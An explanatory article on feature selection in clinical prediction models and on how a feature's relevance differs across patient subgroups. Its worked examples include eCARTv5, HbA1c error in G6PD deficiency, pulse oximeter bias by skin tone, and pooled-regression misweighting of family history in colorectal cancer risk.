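# Flawed feature selection in clinical models: relying too much or too little on features that vary across patient groups

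## Clinical models and how their inputs are chosen

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a certain disease now or that a certain event will follow. Each of these facts is a feature, also called a predictor or variable. Examples include a blood test result, a diagnosis code and a measure of a tumour's texture on a scan. Hospitals record far more facts than most models use, so a person, an algorithm or both must choose which ones to include. This choice is called feature selection. It goes wrong when the chosen features carry no information about the outcome. Problems also arise when a feature predicts well in one group of patients and poorly in another, because a model that weighs it the same for everyone gives it too much weight in some patients and too little in others.

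### From the record to the score

The eCARTv5 model estimates the chance that a patient on an ordinary hospital ward will die there or move to intensive care within the next 24 hours, and the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared it for that use. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025), Churpek, Carey and colleagues trained it on 901,491 admissions to hospitals in Illinois and tested it on 1,769,461 admissions to 21 hospitals in four other states. Its 97 features include the patient's age and body mass index, vital signs, laboratory results, the time of day, and entries that nurses and respiratory therapists make in the chart, such as the percentage of oxygen the patient is breathing. Some features track how a measurement has changed over time.

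Each new entry in the record triggers a new calculation. The software first treats physiologically impossible values as missing. If a feature has no current value, the software carries the last one forward. But lactate and blood gas results expire after 24 hours, because staff tend to order those tests only for patients who are already getting worse.

The features then pass through a series of decision trees. A decision tree repeatedly splits patients by yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the respiratory rate exceeds 24 breaths a minute, and assigns a risk to the group at the end of each branch. During training, the algorithm tries the available features and cut-offs at every split and keeps whichever best separates the patients who deteriorated from those who did not. eCARTv5 uses gradient boosting, which adds small trees one at a time and fits each to the errors of the earlier trees.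 Together the trees produce a probability, which the developers rescaled to a score from 0 to 100. The highest respiratory rate of the previous 24 hours contributed most to the splits, followed by oxygen concentration, the lowest systolic blood pressure and heart rate.

Ward staff need a threshold score above which somebody acts. At a threshold of 93 points, eCARTv5 flagged 51.8% of the cases in which the patient deteriorated within a day, so its false negative rate, the share of true cases that fall below the threshold, was 48.2%. Only 9.0% of the flags were correct. Raising the threshold to 97 points increased the share of correct flags to 14.2%, but it also increased the false negative rate to 61.4%.

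The AUC, which does not depend on any one threshold, is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. eCARTv5 reached 0.834, compared with 0.766 for the National Early Warning Score, a widely used bedside score. Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. In a well-calibrated model, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome.

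*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, because the ranking of patients would not change, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. eCARTv5 is well calibrated at lower scores but understates the risk at the top of its scale.

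Churpek and colleagues also found that the AUC ranged across subgroups from 0.810 in patients with heart failure to 0.909 in obstetric patients. This difference does not show whether the model weights its 97 features correctly in each group, because deterioration may be harder to predict in heart failure even for the best possible model.

### What goes in: records and images

Most of eCARTv5's inputs come from fixed fields in the electronic health record, which also contains free-text notes. *Affordable and real-time antimicrobial resistance prediction from multimodal electronic health records* draws on one Boston hospital's intensive care database, using demographics, diagnoses, procedures, laboratory and microbiology results, charted observations, and the free text of discharge and radiology notes.

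A recorded or missing value means different things for different types of entry. A temperature reading is a measurement. An order for a test reflects a clinician's judgement that the test was worth doing, which is why the lactate results in eCARTv5 expire. Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* that diagnosis codes exist mainly for billing. In *Bias in medical AI*, Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024) describe a hypothetical emergency department model that ranks patients for beds and uses a past code for heart failure as a feature. The model assigns a lower risk when the code is absent, whether the patient has never had heart failure or another hospital holds the record.

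Clinical models vary widely in how many features they use. A systematic review cited in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* found that models built from electronic health records used a median of 27 variables, while Chen and colleagues mention a model for acute kidney injury with 620,000.

Images need a further step, feature extraction, which turns a scan's grid of brightness values into measurements. In hand-crafted radiomics, a radiologist or a program first outlines the region of interest, such as a lung nodule (Cè, Chiriac and colleagues, 2024, *Decoding Radiomics*). Software then applies fixed formulas to the pixels inside the outline. Some formulas give the average brightness or the volume, and others capture texture from how the brightness of neighbouring pixels is related. Researchers can test how stable these measures are by scanning the same person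 twice or having two people draw the outline, and then discard the measures that change too much. The remaining measures form a table with one row per lesion and one column per feature, which can be used in the same kinds of model that work on record data.

A deep network replaces the fixed formulas with many layers of small numerical filters, and training adjusts the filters until the network's output matches the known diagnoses. Researchers can use the values from an inner layer as columns in a table, or have the network predict directly from the image.

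### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, divide automatic selection into filters, wrappers and embedded methods.

A filter scores the features before a model is trained. One common filter computes each feature's correlation with the outcome and drops features whose correlation is near zero. This is quick, but it can miss features that are informative only in combination. Guyon and Elisseeff construct a case in which the outcome occurs when exactly one of two conditions holds. The two conditions together separate the cases cleanly, but neither alone carries any information about the outcome, so a filter that scores them one at a time would drop both.

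A wrapper trains the model on different subsets of features and keeps the subset that predicts best. Twenty-four candidate features give almost 17 million subsets, so developers usually search only a fraction of them. Backward elimination, for example, starts with every feature and removes the least useful one at each step until removing more no longer helps. Chen and colleagues warn that the final set from such stepwise procedures depends on the order in which features are considered.

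Embedded methods select features during training. The best-known example is the lasso, a form of regression. Ordinary regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and uses the weights that fit the training data most closely. The lasso instead minimises the error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. A feature gets a nonzero weight only if this reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty, so many weights end at exactly zero and their features drop out. Developers tune the strength of the penalty by fitting on part of the data and checking on the rest. Decision trees also select features during training, since a feature that never provides the best split has no effect on the prediction.

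Researchers currently use a mix of methods to choose features. *Prediction models for post-induction hypotension in patients undergoing general anesthesia* is a systematic review of 17 studies of models that predict low blood pressure after anaesthesia begins. In five of the studies, researchers screened features one at a time and then ran a regression. In others, they used the lasso, importance rankings or stepwise removal. The final models had between 3 and 49 features, with a median of seven.

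Different methods can pick different features and still predict about equally well. *Comparison of Random Forest and Stepwise Regression for Variable Selection* started from 32 candidate predictors in a screening tool for sepsis in children. A random forest (many trees, each grown on a random part of the data) kept 22 of them and stepwise regression kept 17, with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.80. *AutoScore* (Xie, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) predicted deaths among intensive care patients with an AUC of 0.780 from nine features and 0.778 from all 24. A good AUC is therefore weak evidence that a procedure has found the right features.

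Embedded selection does not always remove many variables. In *Variable selection for clinical prediction models in low-dimensional data*, Vey, Heinze and Kieser (2026) simulated patients with 15 variables, eight of which influenced the outcome. Gradient boosting and the elastic net, which adds a second penalty to the lasso, kept nearly all 15, and they kept more as the sample grew. Stepwise linear regression was better in most scenarios at keeping the real predictors and excluding the rest.

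People also choose inputs by hand. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, a test that clinicians order when they suspect serious infection, uses at most 22 objective measurements. Its developers left out subjective assessments and treatments to limit overfitting (fitting the quirks of the training data) and help the model work at new hospitals (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026, *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*).

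A deep network that starts from raw images selects features implicitly. Training strengthens the weights on pixel patterns that reduce the error and weakens the others. There is no list of inputs from which a clinician could remove an item.

### Relevance and reliance

A feature's relevance in a subgroup is how much it improves the best possible prediction for those patients. Reliance is how much a given model's predictions depend on the feature. A model may rely heavily on a feature that is barely relevant, or ignore one that would help.

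Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, put a closely related distinction in mathematical form. Write R for a model's average prediction error over a population. The intrinsic importance of a feature is

R(best model without the feature) − R(best model with it).

*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) sets out this definition, which describes the population and does not depend on any particular algorithm. Intrinsic importance becomes relevance within a subgroup when the error is averaged over that subgroup alone. Extrinsic importance, one of several ways to measure reliance, applies the same subtraction to fitted models, so it depends on the training data, the learning method and its settings.

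For squared error, Zhao and Williamson show that extrinsic importance minus intrinsic importance equals the mean squared distance of the fitted model without the feature from its ideal, minus the same distance for the fitted model with the feature. This gap closes as both fitted models approach their ideals, but it can persist in small samples with many features. The gap is also zero when both fitted models are equally far from their ideals, so matching importance figures do not prove that the weights are right.

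The better reference point is the weight that the best model for the subgroup would use. Over-reliance means giving a feature more weight in a subgroup than that model would, and under-reliance means giving it less. Suppose the best model for patients under 40 adds four points of risk for each step up in a blood test, while the best model for patients over 70 adds one. A single model that adds three points for everyone under-relies on the test in younger patients and over-relies on it in older ones. Boosted trees and deep networks have no single weight per feature, so the comparison for them is how much the predicted risk changes when the feature changes.

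In practice, nobody knows the best model for a subgroup, and estimates of it get worse as the subgroup gets smaller. Features also overlap. The 24 candidates of Xie and colleagues include both haemoglobin and haematocrit, two measures of red blood cells that rise and fall together. Either can stand in for the other, so a lasso may keep only one, and the weight on haemoglobin alone then means little. It makes more sense to judge the two together, and Zhao and Williamson define importance for groups of features as well as for single ones.

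### The claims of Nakayama and colleagues

Nakayama, Matos and colleagues (2024) review AI in eye care in *Unmasking biases and navigating pitfalls in the ophthalmic artificial intelligence lifecycle*, listing the pitfalls at each of seven steps from data collection to monitoring after deployment. In a short paragraph on flawed feature engineering or selection during model development, they write that the relevance of features may vary across patient subgroups. Developers who work with tabular data or traditional image analysis therefore risk relying too much or too little on certain features. They add that not every feature that can be extracted from records or eye scans is relevant, and that including irrelevant ones may worsen performance. They call the input of domain experts "paramount".

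The paragraph gives no data or citations for these claims, and some are stronger than others. One well-documented case would support the claim that relevance "may vary", but showing that experts are paramount would require comparing models that use expert-chosen inputs with models that use algorithm-chosen ones. The claim about irrelevant features is disputed in practice. Churpek and colleagues deliberately did no feature selection for eCARTv5, and kept all 97 features because earlier research suggested that selection can make tree-based models less accurate.

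## Why a feature predicts well in one group and poorly in another

A feature can be more useful in one group of patients than in another because the disease develops differently in the two groups, or because devices and staff measure the feature less accurately in one of them. One group may also get fewer tests and diagnoses, or its members may be too similar for the feature to distinguish them. These causes need different corrections because some change the weight that the best model for the group would give the feature, while others mainly change the group's baseline risk or how much the feature adds to a prediction.

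### Different biology

Men store more fat around their organs than women do before menopause, and they tend to develop fatty liver disease at younger ages. Jamalinia, Targher and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease*, examined whether the features that predict the disease also differ between men and women. They studied 446 adults at a cardiology centre, where a technician used ultrasound to check each liver for fat. They trained eight kinds of model on routine clinical data from men, from women and from both together, and tested them on patients held back from training.

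The best model for men had an AUC of 0.793, compared with 0.681 for the best model for women. Daily sitting time ranked first among the men's features, and kidney function also ranked high. Waist circumference, body mass index and a family history of fatty liver mattered more in women.

The rankings are weak evidence that relevance differs by sex. The team ranked features in the men's gradient boosting model by how much each improved the trees' splits, and in the women's logistic regression model by the size of each feature's weight. These two methods could rank features differently even for the same patients. The AUC gap is also uncertain, because the test sets held only 55 men and 79 women and the team chose the best of the eight models by its results on those same people. Cross-validation also showed the gap, but it used the same 446 adults. Jamalinia and colleagues suggest that the women's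 model did worse partly because the data lacked features such as number of pregnancies. If so, the features that both models used could still be equally relevant in both sexes.

An interaction test checks whether an effect differs between groups by more than chance would produce. For estimates b₁ and b₂ from two separate groups, it computes

z = (b₁ − b₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²),

where SE is the standard error, a measure of an estimate's uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so a reader can do this test from published intervals. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to a p-value under 0.05. The same arithmetic works for two AUCs. The intervals in the fatty liver study were 0.680 to 0.904 for men and 0.582 to 0.781 for women, which gives a z of about 1.5 and a p-value of 0.14. A gap at least this large would therefore appear about one time in seven if the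 two models were equally accurate.

Albumin, a blood protein made by the liver, is another proposed example. Low albumin is associated with a higher risk of death, and some published work reports that it predicts death better in men than in women. In *Appetite and its association with mortality in patients with advanced cancer*, moderately low albumin was associated with a death rate 2.46 times as high among men (interval 1.63 to 3.72) and 1.43 times as high among women (0.97 to 2.12). Only the ratio for men is statistically significant, but that does not make the difference between the ratios significant, and an interaction test on their logarithms gives a p-value of 0.06.

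Larger studies of people without advanced cancer mostly find little difference by sex. *The association between hypoalbuminemia and risk of death*, which draws on the Moli-sani cohort, reports a p-value of 0.071 for a sex difference in total mortality. *Plasma albumin and calcium concentrations, and long-term mortality* found that, among Swedish primary care patients aged 48 to 62, low albumin went with a death rate 4.42 times as high in women and 4.52 times as high in men. Men and women may still need different cut-offs. *Albumin and all-cause mortality risk in insurance applicants* (2010) followed 1.7 million people and found that the risk of death reached one and a half times the reference level at about 3.8 g/dL in women but 4.1 g/dL in men under 70. In every age and sex group, that point fell within the lowest 5 to 10% of albumin values. This suggests that normal albumin levels differ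 between the sexes more than the link between low albumin and death does.

In the same cohorts, the association between low albumin and death changes with age in opposite directions. In Moli-sani, low albumin was associated with an 83% higher death rate in people aged 65 or over but only a 3% higher rate in younger people (p < 0.0001 for the difference). In the Swedish patients, the ratio was highest in the younger age groups and fell to about 1.4 to 1.5 in the oldest. One possible reason is that the Swedish data cover only patients who had an albumin test in primary care, and a younger patient who gets that test may already be ill. A difference between groups can therefore be significant in an interaction test in one dataset and reverse in another, so replication also matters.

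### Different accuracy of measurement

Random error in a feature weakens its apparent link with the outcome, an effect that statisticians call regression dilution. If the recorded value is the true value x plus a random error e, a regression on recorded values gives

observed slope = true slope × σx² / (σx² + σe²),

where σx² is the variance of the true values among the patients and σe² is the variance of the error. The formula assumes a single feature and an error unrelated to both the true value and the outcome.

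Suppose that true systolic blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 mmHg in each of two groups, and that every extra 10 mmHg adds 2 points of risk in both. In one group, nurses average several careful readings, and the error has a standard deviation of 7.5 mmHg. The fraction of variance in the recorded readings that comes from true differences between patients is 225 / (225 + 56.25) = 0.8, so the observed slope is 1.6 points per 10 mmHg. In the other group, nurses take a single hurried reading, and the error has a standard deviation of 15 mmHg. The fraction falls to 0.5 and the slope to 1.0. True blood pressure has the same effect on risk in both groups, but the best weight for a model that uses only recorded readings differs between them.

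An error that pushes every reading in the same direction shifts the predictions up or down without changing the slope. HbA1c, the standard blood test for diabetes, has this problem in some patients. It measures the share of haemoglobin that has glucose attached, which reflects average blood sugar over two to three months. *Rethinking HbA1c* (Babb de Villiers, 2026) explains that in people with G6PD deficiency, an inherited enzyme disorder, red blood cells die early, so glucose has less time to attach.

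Martin, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *Undiagnosed G6PD deficiency in Black and Asian individuals is prevalent*, combined gene sequences and health records from about 510,000 people in two British cohorts. Around 1 in 7 Black men and 1 in 63 Asian men carried a variant that causes the deficiency. Carriers' average HbA1c was 0.9 percentage points lower than that of non-carriers, although their glucose levels hardly differed. *HbA1c underperforms in identifying abnormal glucose tolerance* reports a shift of the same size in a cohort of Africans living in America. Everyone with the deficiency in that cohort had an HbA1c of 5.6% or lower, below the 5.7% cut-off for further concern, so the test missed all those with an abnormal glucose tolerance test.

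Martin, Samuel and colleagues also calculated how this affects QDiabetes, a model that British doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within ten years. One version uses only clinical risk factors, and another adds HbA1c. The first version estimated a 48.6% risk for each of two simulated 40-year-old Black men with identical risk factors. The team then gave one man an HbA1c of 6.2%, the average for non-carriers who later developed diabetes, and the other 5.6%, the average for carriers who did. The second version estimated a 71% risk for the non-carrier and 30% for the carrier.

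The same pattern appeared in real patients. Among Black men who later developed diabetes, adding HbA1c to the model lowered the true-positive rate (the share of future cases flagged as high risk) by 27.7% in non-carriers and 75.0% in carriers. The models with and without HbA1c use different cut-offs for high risk, which may explain some of the drop in both groups but cannot explain the difference between them. In carriers, a low HbA1c partly reflects short-lived red cells, so the model relies on it too much as a sign of low blood sugar.

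The evidence is less consistent for sickle cell trait, in which a person carries one copy of the sickle cell gene but doesn't have the disease. ADLM's *Common diabetes test could miss the condition* (2026), a press release from a laboratory medicine association, describes a study at a hospital in Ghana that measured the same blood samples by two methods. In 198 people with the trait, average HbA1c was 5.1% by an antibody-based method and 5.9% by a method that separates the types of haemoglobin. The antibody method put 11.1% of them in the prediabetes range, compared with 34.5% for the other method. In people with normal haemoglobin, the methods agreed closely.

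The Ghanaian comparison had no independent measure of blood sugar, but two other studies did. *Association of sickle cell trait with hemoglobin A1c in African Americans*, by Lacy, Wellenius and colleagues, covered 4,620 Black American adults. At similar glucose levels, average HbA1c was 5.7% with the trait and 6.0% without it, according to the medical news service Healio (2017). ACP's *Alternative measures didn't help in conditions thought to affect accuracy of HbA1c* (2025) summarises a study of 192 Ugandans with type 2 diabetes who wore continuous glucose monitors, usually for two weeks. The study found no evidence that the trait changed how HbA1c relates to glucose, though only 42 participants had it. *Impact of haemoglobin variants on the diagnostic sensitivity of glycated haemoglobin* also found common laboratory methods reliable in people with the trait in sub-Saharan Africa. The size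 of the error probably depends on the laboratory method. If so, a model that pools HbA1c results from several hospitals could need a different correction for each hospital.

The error in pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a fingertip, is better established. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) compared five home devices with arterial blood samples from 903 intensive care patients in England. They measured skin tone with an instrument, whereas many earlier studies had used ethnicity as a proxy. On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin.

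That difference matters near a cut-off, such as the reading of 94% or lower at which national guidance advised home users to seek medical help. When the true level was 92% or lower, the devices read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements in patients with dark skin, depending on the device, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% in patients with light skin. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for clinicians, cites an earlier study that grouped patients by race and found that 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients had dangerously low oxygen despite readings of 92% to 96%. A model that treats these readings as accurate will tend to understate the risk in patients with darker skin.

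### Different access to tests and care

A diagnosis enters the record only if somebody looks for it, so patients with no recorded diagnosis can have a different risk in each group. Suppose a condition affects 20% of patients in each of two groups and raises the risk of an outcome from 10% to 30%. Doctors have recorded the condition in 90% of the people who have it in the group with good access to care, but in only 30% in the other group. Patients with a recorded diagnosis have a 30% risk in both groups. Patients without one have a 10.5% risk in the first group and a 13.0% risk in the second, because more of the second group's undiagnosed patients have the condition.

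The best weight for the code falls only slightly, from 19.5 points of risk to 17.0, but its relevance falls much more. The code picks out 18% of patients in the first group and only 6% in the second, where it explains less than a third as much of the variation in outcomes. A model built on the first group would also understate the risk of patients without the code, who make up most of the second group.

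Such codes can be very incomplete, as with G6PD deficiency. Martin, Samuel and colleagues found that fewer than 1 in 50 male carriers had the diagnosis in their records, and Britain's health service does not routinely screen for it. Among 1,000 Black men, about 151 would carry the variant and at most two would have it on record. A man with no recorded diagnosis would still have about a 15% chance of being a carrier, so the code would barely help identify whose HbA1c to distrust. Records also often omit haemoglobin E trait, which tends to raise HbA1c in British testing. Three in four carriers in a British Bangladeshi and Pakistani cohort had no diagnosis on record, according to Babb de Villiers.

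These figures measure how often doctors miss a condition, but not how much of the gap between groups comes from poorer access to care. One way to limit the problem is to compare patients who see doctors about equally often, because people with more visits have more chances to receive a diagnosis. In *Nationwide EHR-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Prediction Using Demographic-Stratified Models*, Chang, Guadarrama-Sistos-Vazquez and colleagues (2026) matched each patient with chronic sinusitis to a similar person without it, partly by number of visits. Their endoscopy and imaging features still record only that a patient had the procedure, so a person who never got a referral and a person who did not need one look the same in the data.

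### A narrower range of values

A feature predicts poorly in a group where patients all have nearly the same value. Suppose an outcome score rises by 2 for each unit of a feature, and everything else contributes a variance of 100. In a group where the feature has a standard deviation of 5, it contributes a variance of 2² × 5² = 100, half the total. In a group where its standard deviation is only 2, it contributes 16 out of 116, or 14%. The correct weight is 2 in both groups, so a pooled model that uses this weight does not over-rely on the feature in the second group, even though the feature helps less there.

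Measurement error complicates this because the dilution formula depends on the spread of true values as well as the error. In the blood pressure example, careful readings gave a fraction of 0.8. If the true pressures in a group had a standard deviation of 7.5 mmHg instead of 15, the same readings would give a fraction of 0.5, and the best weight would also fall.

Metabolic syndrome is a possible clinical example. A person has it if they meet at least three of five conditions: a large waist, high triglycerides, low HDL cholesterol, high blood pressure and high fasting glucose. In *Non-Invasive Prediction of Metabolic Syndrome Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Berdaweel, Al-Azzam and colleagues (2026) predicted it in 1,674 Jordanian outpatients from 12 features that need no blood test. BMI, age and body weight contributed most to the predictions of their random forest. The model's AUC was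 0.747 in people with a BMI of 25 to 29.9 (interval 0.705 to 0.785) and 0.592 in people with a BMI of 30 or more (0.543 to 0.639). The gap is almost five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Berdaweel and colleagues suggest that body measurements may distinguish patients less well when everyone in the group is obese, but they add that their data cannot establish the mechanism. A narrower range of BMI is probably not the whole explanation. The overweight band has the higher AUC but is only five BMI points wide, whereas the obese band has no upper limit. A ceiling effect may explain the difference better. Most obese people already meet the waist criterion, so a still higher BMI adds little, while in the overweight band a few extra kilograms can put someone over the cut-off. But the AUC is for all 12 features together, so it does not show how much of the loss comes from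 BMI.

### Different lists from separate selection

If a feature's relevance differs between groups, researchers can select features separately for each group. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race*, which covers colorectal cancer and advanced precancerous growths. They used data from screening colonoscopies in the Cleveland area of 1,457 European Americans, 92 of whom had either condition, and 936 African Americans, 79 of whom did. For each group, they drew 1,000 random resamples of the patients, ran backward elimination on each, and kept the features that remained most often.

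Both models used age and years of smoking. The European American model also used sex, BMI, family history and calcium, while the African American model also used diabetes and red meat.

Small samples can produce different feature lists for two groups even when nothing differs between the groups. Suppose eight features have the same modest effect in both groups, and the samples are just large enough for selection to pick each feature half the time. Each feature then has a one in four chance of making both lists, so on average the lists would share two features, and four others would appear on only one list. The procedure of Sun and colleagues could produce this kind of mismatch, because a feature could qualify by being selected in just over 40% of the resamples.

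The separate models also ranked patients little better than the pooled model. Among European Americans, the AUC was 0.653 with the pooled model and 0.655 with the separate one; among African Americans, it was 0.635 and 0.637. Calibration did improve for African Americans. A test for mismatch between predicted and observed risks gave a p-value of 0.011 for the pooled model, which indicates poor calibration, and 0.810 for the separate one. But Sun and colleagues tested the models on the same patients they had used to build them, which favours a model fitted to one group alone. They say the models need independent validation.

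Their study also includes the Area Deprivation Index, which summarises a neighbourhood's poverty, education, housing and employment, which can affect residents' access to care. The index's effect may differ between European Americans and African Americans, but the study is too small to show it. A 10-point rise in the index multiplied the odds of disease by 1.24 in European Americans (interval 1.03 to 1.50) and by 1.07 in African Americans (0.89 to 1.28). Only the first result is statistically significant, and Sun and colleagues treat the index as a predictor only for European Americans. However, an interaction test on the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.27, so the difference between the groups is not statistically significant.

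Comparing a feature's values across groups also does not show whether its link with the outcome differs between them. Chang and colleagues justified fitting six separate sinusitis models partly by showing that 87 of their 100 features had different distributions across six groups defined by age and sex. But nasal polyps, for example, could be more common in older men and still raise the probability of sinusitis by the same amount in everyone. An interaction test would have compared the features' links with the outcome across groups.

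Interaction tests need a lot of data. If a sample is split into two equal halves, the standard error of the estimate from each half is √2 times that of the estimate from the whole, and subtracting one estimate from the other multiplies the standard error by √2 again. The standard error of the difference is therefore twice that of the effect in the full sample, so detecting a difference as large as the effect takes four times as many patients as detecting the effect. This helps explain why the clearest differences here involve large errors or many measurements. The HbA1c shift in G6PD deficiency appears in both British and American cohorts, and the oximeter error appears across five devices and 11,018 paired readings. The difference in AUC between overweight and obese people is also statistically significant in an interaction test, though it comes from one dataset. The sex differences in fatty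 liver and the racial difference in the effect of neighbourhood deprivation are not significant, and both come from fewer than 300 patients with the disease.

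## How pooled training misweights features

When a feature's link with the outcome differs between two groups, a model that gives the feature one weight for everyone can be right for at most one of them. Nakayama and colleagues do not explain how large the resulting error will be or which group it will affect. For linear regression, both can be calculated exactly, because the single weight is an average of the groups' own weights plus a correction for any difference between the groups' averages.

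### What a pooled slope averages

The slope of a regression on one feature is the covariance of the feature and the outcome (how much the two vary together) divided by the variance of the feature. When patients from two groups go into the same regression, part of the covariance comes from variation among patients within each group, and the rest comes from differences between the groups' averages. The variance splits in the same way. For groups A and B, this gives

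pooled slope = (sA·vA·bA + sB·vB·bB + sA·sB·dx·dy) / (sA·vA + sB·vB + sA·sB·dx²).

Here s is a group's share of the patients, v is the variance of the feature within the group, and b is the slope from a regression on that group alone. The groups' average feature values differ by dx, and their average outcomes by dy.

If the groups have the same average feature value, dx is zero, and the pooled slope is the average of the two group slopes, weighted by group size times feature variance. In the earlier example, a blood test adds four points of risk per step in patients under 40 and one point in patients over 70. If two thirds of the patients are under 40 and results vary equally in both groups, the pooled slope is 3. If the groups are the same size but the standard deviation is twice as large in the older patients, their slope gets four times the weight and the pooled slope falls to 1.6. Variance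 matters because a group whose members all have nearly the same result provides little information about the slope.

The between-group term can push the pooled slope outside the range of the group slopes. Suppose again that two thirds of the patients are under 40 and that the test has a variance of 1 in each group, but the older patients' results are two steps higher on average and their average risk is 20 points higher, mostly for reasons unrelated to the test. The pooled slope is then 6.3, so the model relies too much on the test in both groups because the test partly stands in for age. If the older patients' average risk were 10 points lower than the younger patients', the slope would be −0.8, and the model would predict lower risk for higher results, even though higher results go with higher risk in both groups.

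The same split applies when people are grouped by school, clinic or hospital. *Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation* (Hait, 2026) analysed 8,363 children in 753 schools and found that differences between schools supplied about 28% of the weight in one pooled coefficient and 10% in another. In a model trained on patients from many hospitals, much of a feature's weight could therefore come from differences between the hospitals.

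Adding the group label as an input gives each group its own baseline risk and removes the between-group term. In the blood test example, the slope goes back to 3, which is still wrong for both groups. *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects* (Juodis and Weidner, 2026) sets out the general result, which the economist Joshua Angrist published in 1998. Juodis and Weidner note that it holds for one feature at a time. With several features, a group difference in one feature's effect can also distort the weights on the others.

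If a share p of a group has a yes/no feature, the feature's variance in that group is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the group has it and about 0.05 when 5% do. If the feature is rare in every group, p(1 − p) is close to p, so a group's weight is roughly its share of the patients who have the feature. The weights can differ widely from the makeup of the data. In an example from *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), 13% of job postings are for remote work, but the effect for those postings gets 81% of the weight in a regression coefficient.

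### Family history and colorectal cancer

*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) documents this kind of misweighting in a real risk model. The study used a cohort of 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the southeastern United States, recruited mainly at community health centres, of whom 69.1% were Black and 30.9% white. None had colorectal cancer at the start, and over the next ten years 1.5% of the Black participants and 1.3% of the white participants developed it.

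The feature was whether a parent or full sibling had had colorectal cancer. Among white participants, 8.4% reported such a history and 4.4% did not know. Among Black participants, 5.9% reported one and 7.2% did not know. Zink and colleagues counted participants who did not know as having no known history.

They first fitted a separate logistic regression for each group, with age and family history as inputs. The odds ratio for family history is the odds of cancer with a history divided by the odds without one. It was 1.74 in white participants (95% interval 1.25 to 2.38) and 0.98 in Black participants (0.72 to 1.29).

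They then built a race-blind model for everyone, using the inputs of a risk tool from the US National Institutes of Health, such as age, sex, past screening, polyps, smoking and exercise. Its odds ratio for family history was 1.26. A race-adjusted model added an indicator for Black participants and an interaction term, which lets the weight on family history differ by race. The odds ratio for family history was 1.80 in white participants, and the interaction was 0.56 (0.37 to 0.87), so the odds ratio in Black participants was 1.80 × 0.56, or about 1.02. The race-blind model therefore relies too little on family history in white participants and too much in Black participants.

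The pooled-slope formula is only approximate for logistic regression, where the slopes are logarithms of odds ratios, but it predicts the race-blind odds ratio well. Black participants made up 69% of the cohort but get 62% of the weight, because fewer of them reported a history. Averaging the logarithms of the two groups' odds ratios, 1.02 and 1.80, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38 gives an odds ratio of 1.27. The between-group term lowers this to about 1.24, because Black participants reported less family history but had a higher cancer rate.

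The race-adjusted model fitted the data better (p < 0.001) but ranked people only slightly better. In the half of the cohort that Zink and colleagues held back for testing, the AUC rose from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants (p = 0.006) and from 0.612 to 0.613 among white participants (p = 0.586). For all participants together, it rose from 0.606 to 0.613 (p = 0.057). Large changes were unlikely because only 6.7% of participants had reported a family history and the model's other inputs stayed the same.

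Calibration and the makeup of the high-risk group changed more. The race-blind model understated risk in Black participants and overstated it in white participants, and the race-adjusted model was better calibrated for both. Black participants made up 66.1% of the top half of predicted risk under the race-blind model and 74.4% under the race-adjusted one. The shift was similar in the top 25%, 10% and 1%.

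This increase in the Black share of the high-risk group comes from the indicator for race, which gave Black participants without a known family history 1.38 times the odds of white participants without one. The corrected weight on family history would on its own reduce the Black share, because it lowers the predicted risk of Black participants with a history and raises that of white participants with one. The study thus supports two separate claims, that pooling put the wrong weight on family history and that leaving out race gave each group the wrong baseline. The second error affected far more people, though whether race belongs in a model at all is a wider dispute.

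### Do missing records explain the difference?

Zink and colleagues attribute the weak link in Black participants largely to poorer recording. If clinicians ask Black patients about relatives less often, or if patients have less information about them, some people with a family history will be in the "no history" group and make the two groups look more alike. This is the yes/no counterpart of regression dilution. But the effect is small when the feature is uncommon. If nobody wrongly reports a history, and if missing records are unrelated to who gets cancer,

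recorded ratio = true ratio / (1 + f × (true ratio − 1)),

where f is the share of people without a recorded history who in fact have one.

Suppose the true ratio is 1.74 in both groups and 8.4% of Black participants had a family history, the same share as white participants reported. The data would then have missed a family history in 2.5% of Black participants. They would make up 2.7% of the 94.1% without a recorded history, and the recorded ratio would fall only to 1.71. If every Black participant who answered "don't know" had a family history, that share would be 7.7% and the ratio 1.65. Missed histories alone could lower the ratio to 1.29, the top of the interval for Black participants, only if 47% of those without a recorded history had one, and they could not lower it below 1.

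Missed histories also explain little of the difference in baseline risk. With f at 2.7%, they would raise the average risk of Black participants without a recorded history by about 2%, but their odds were 38% higher than those of white participants. Zink and colleagues say this difference probably has several other causes, including unequal access to screening and care.

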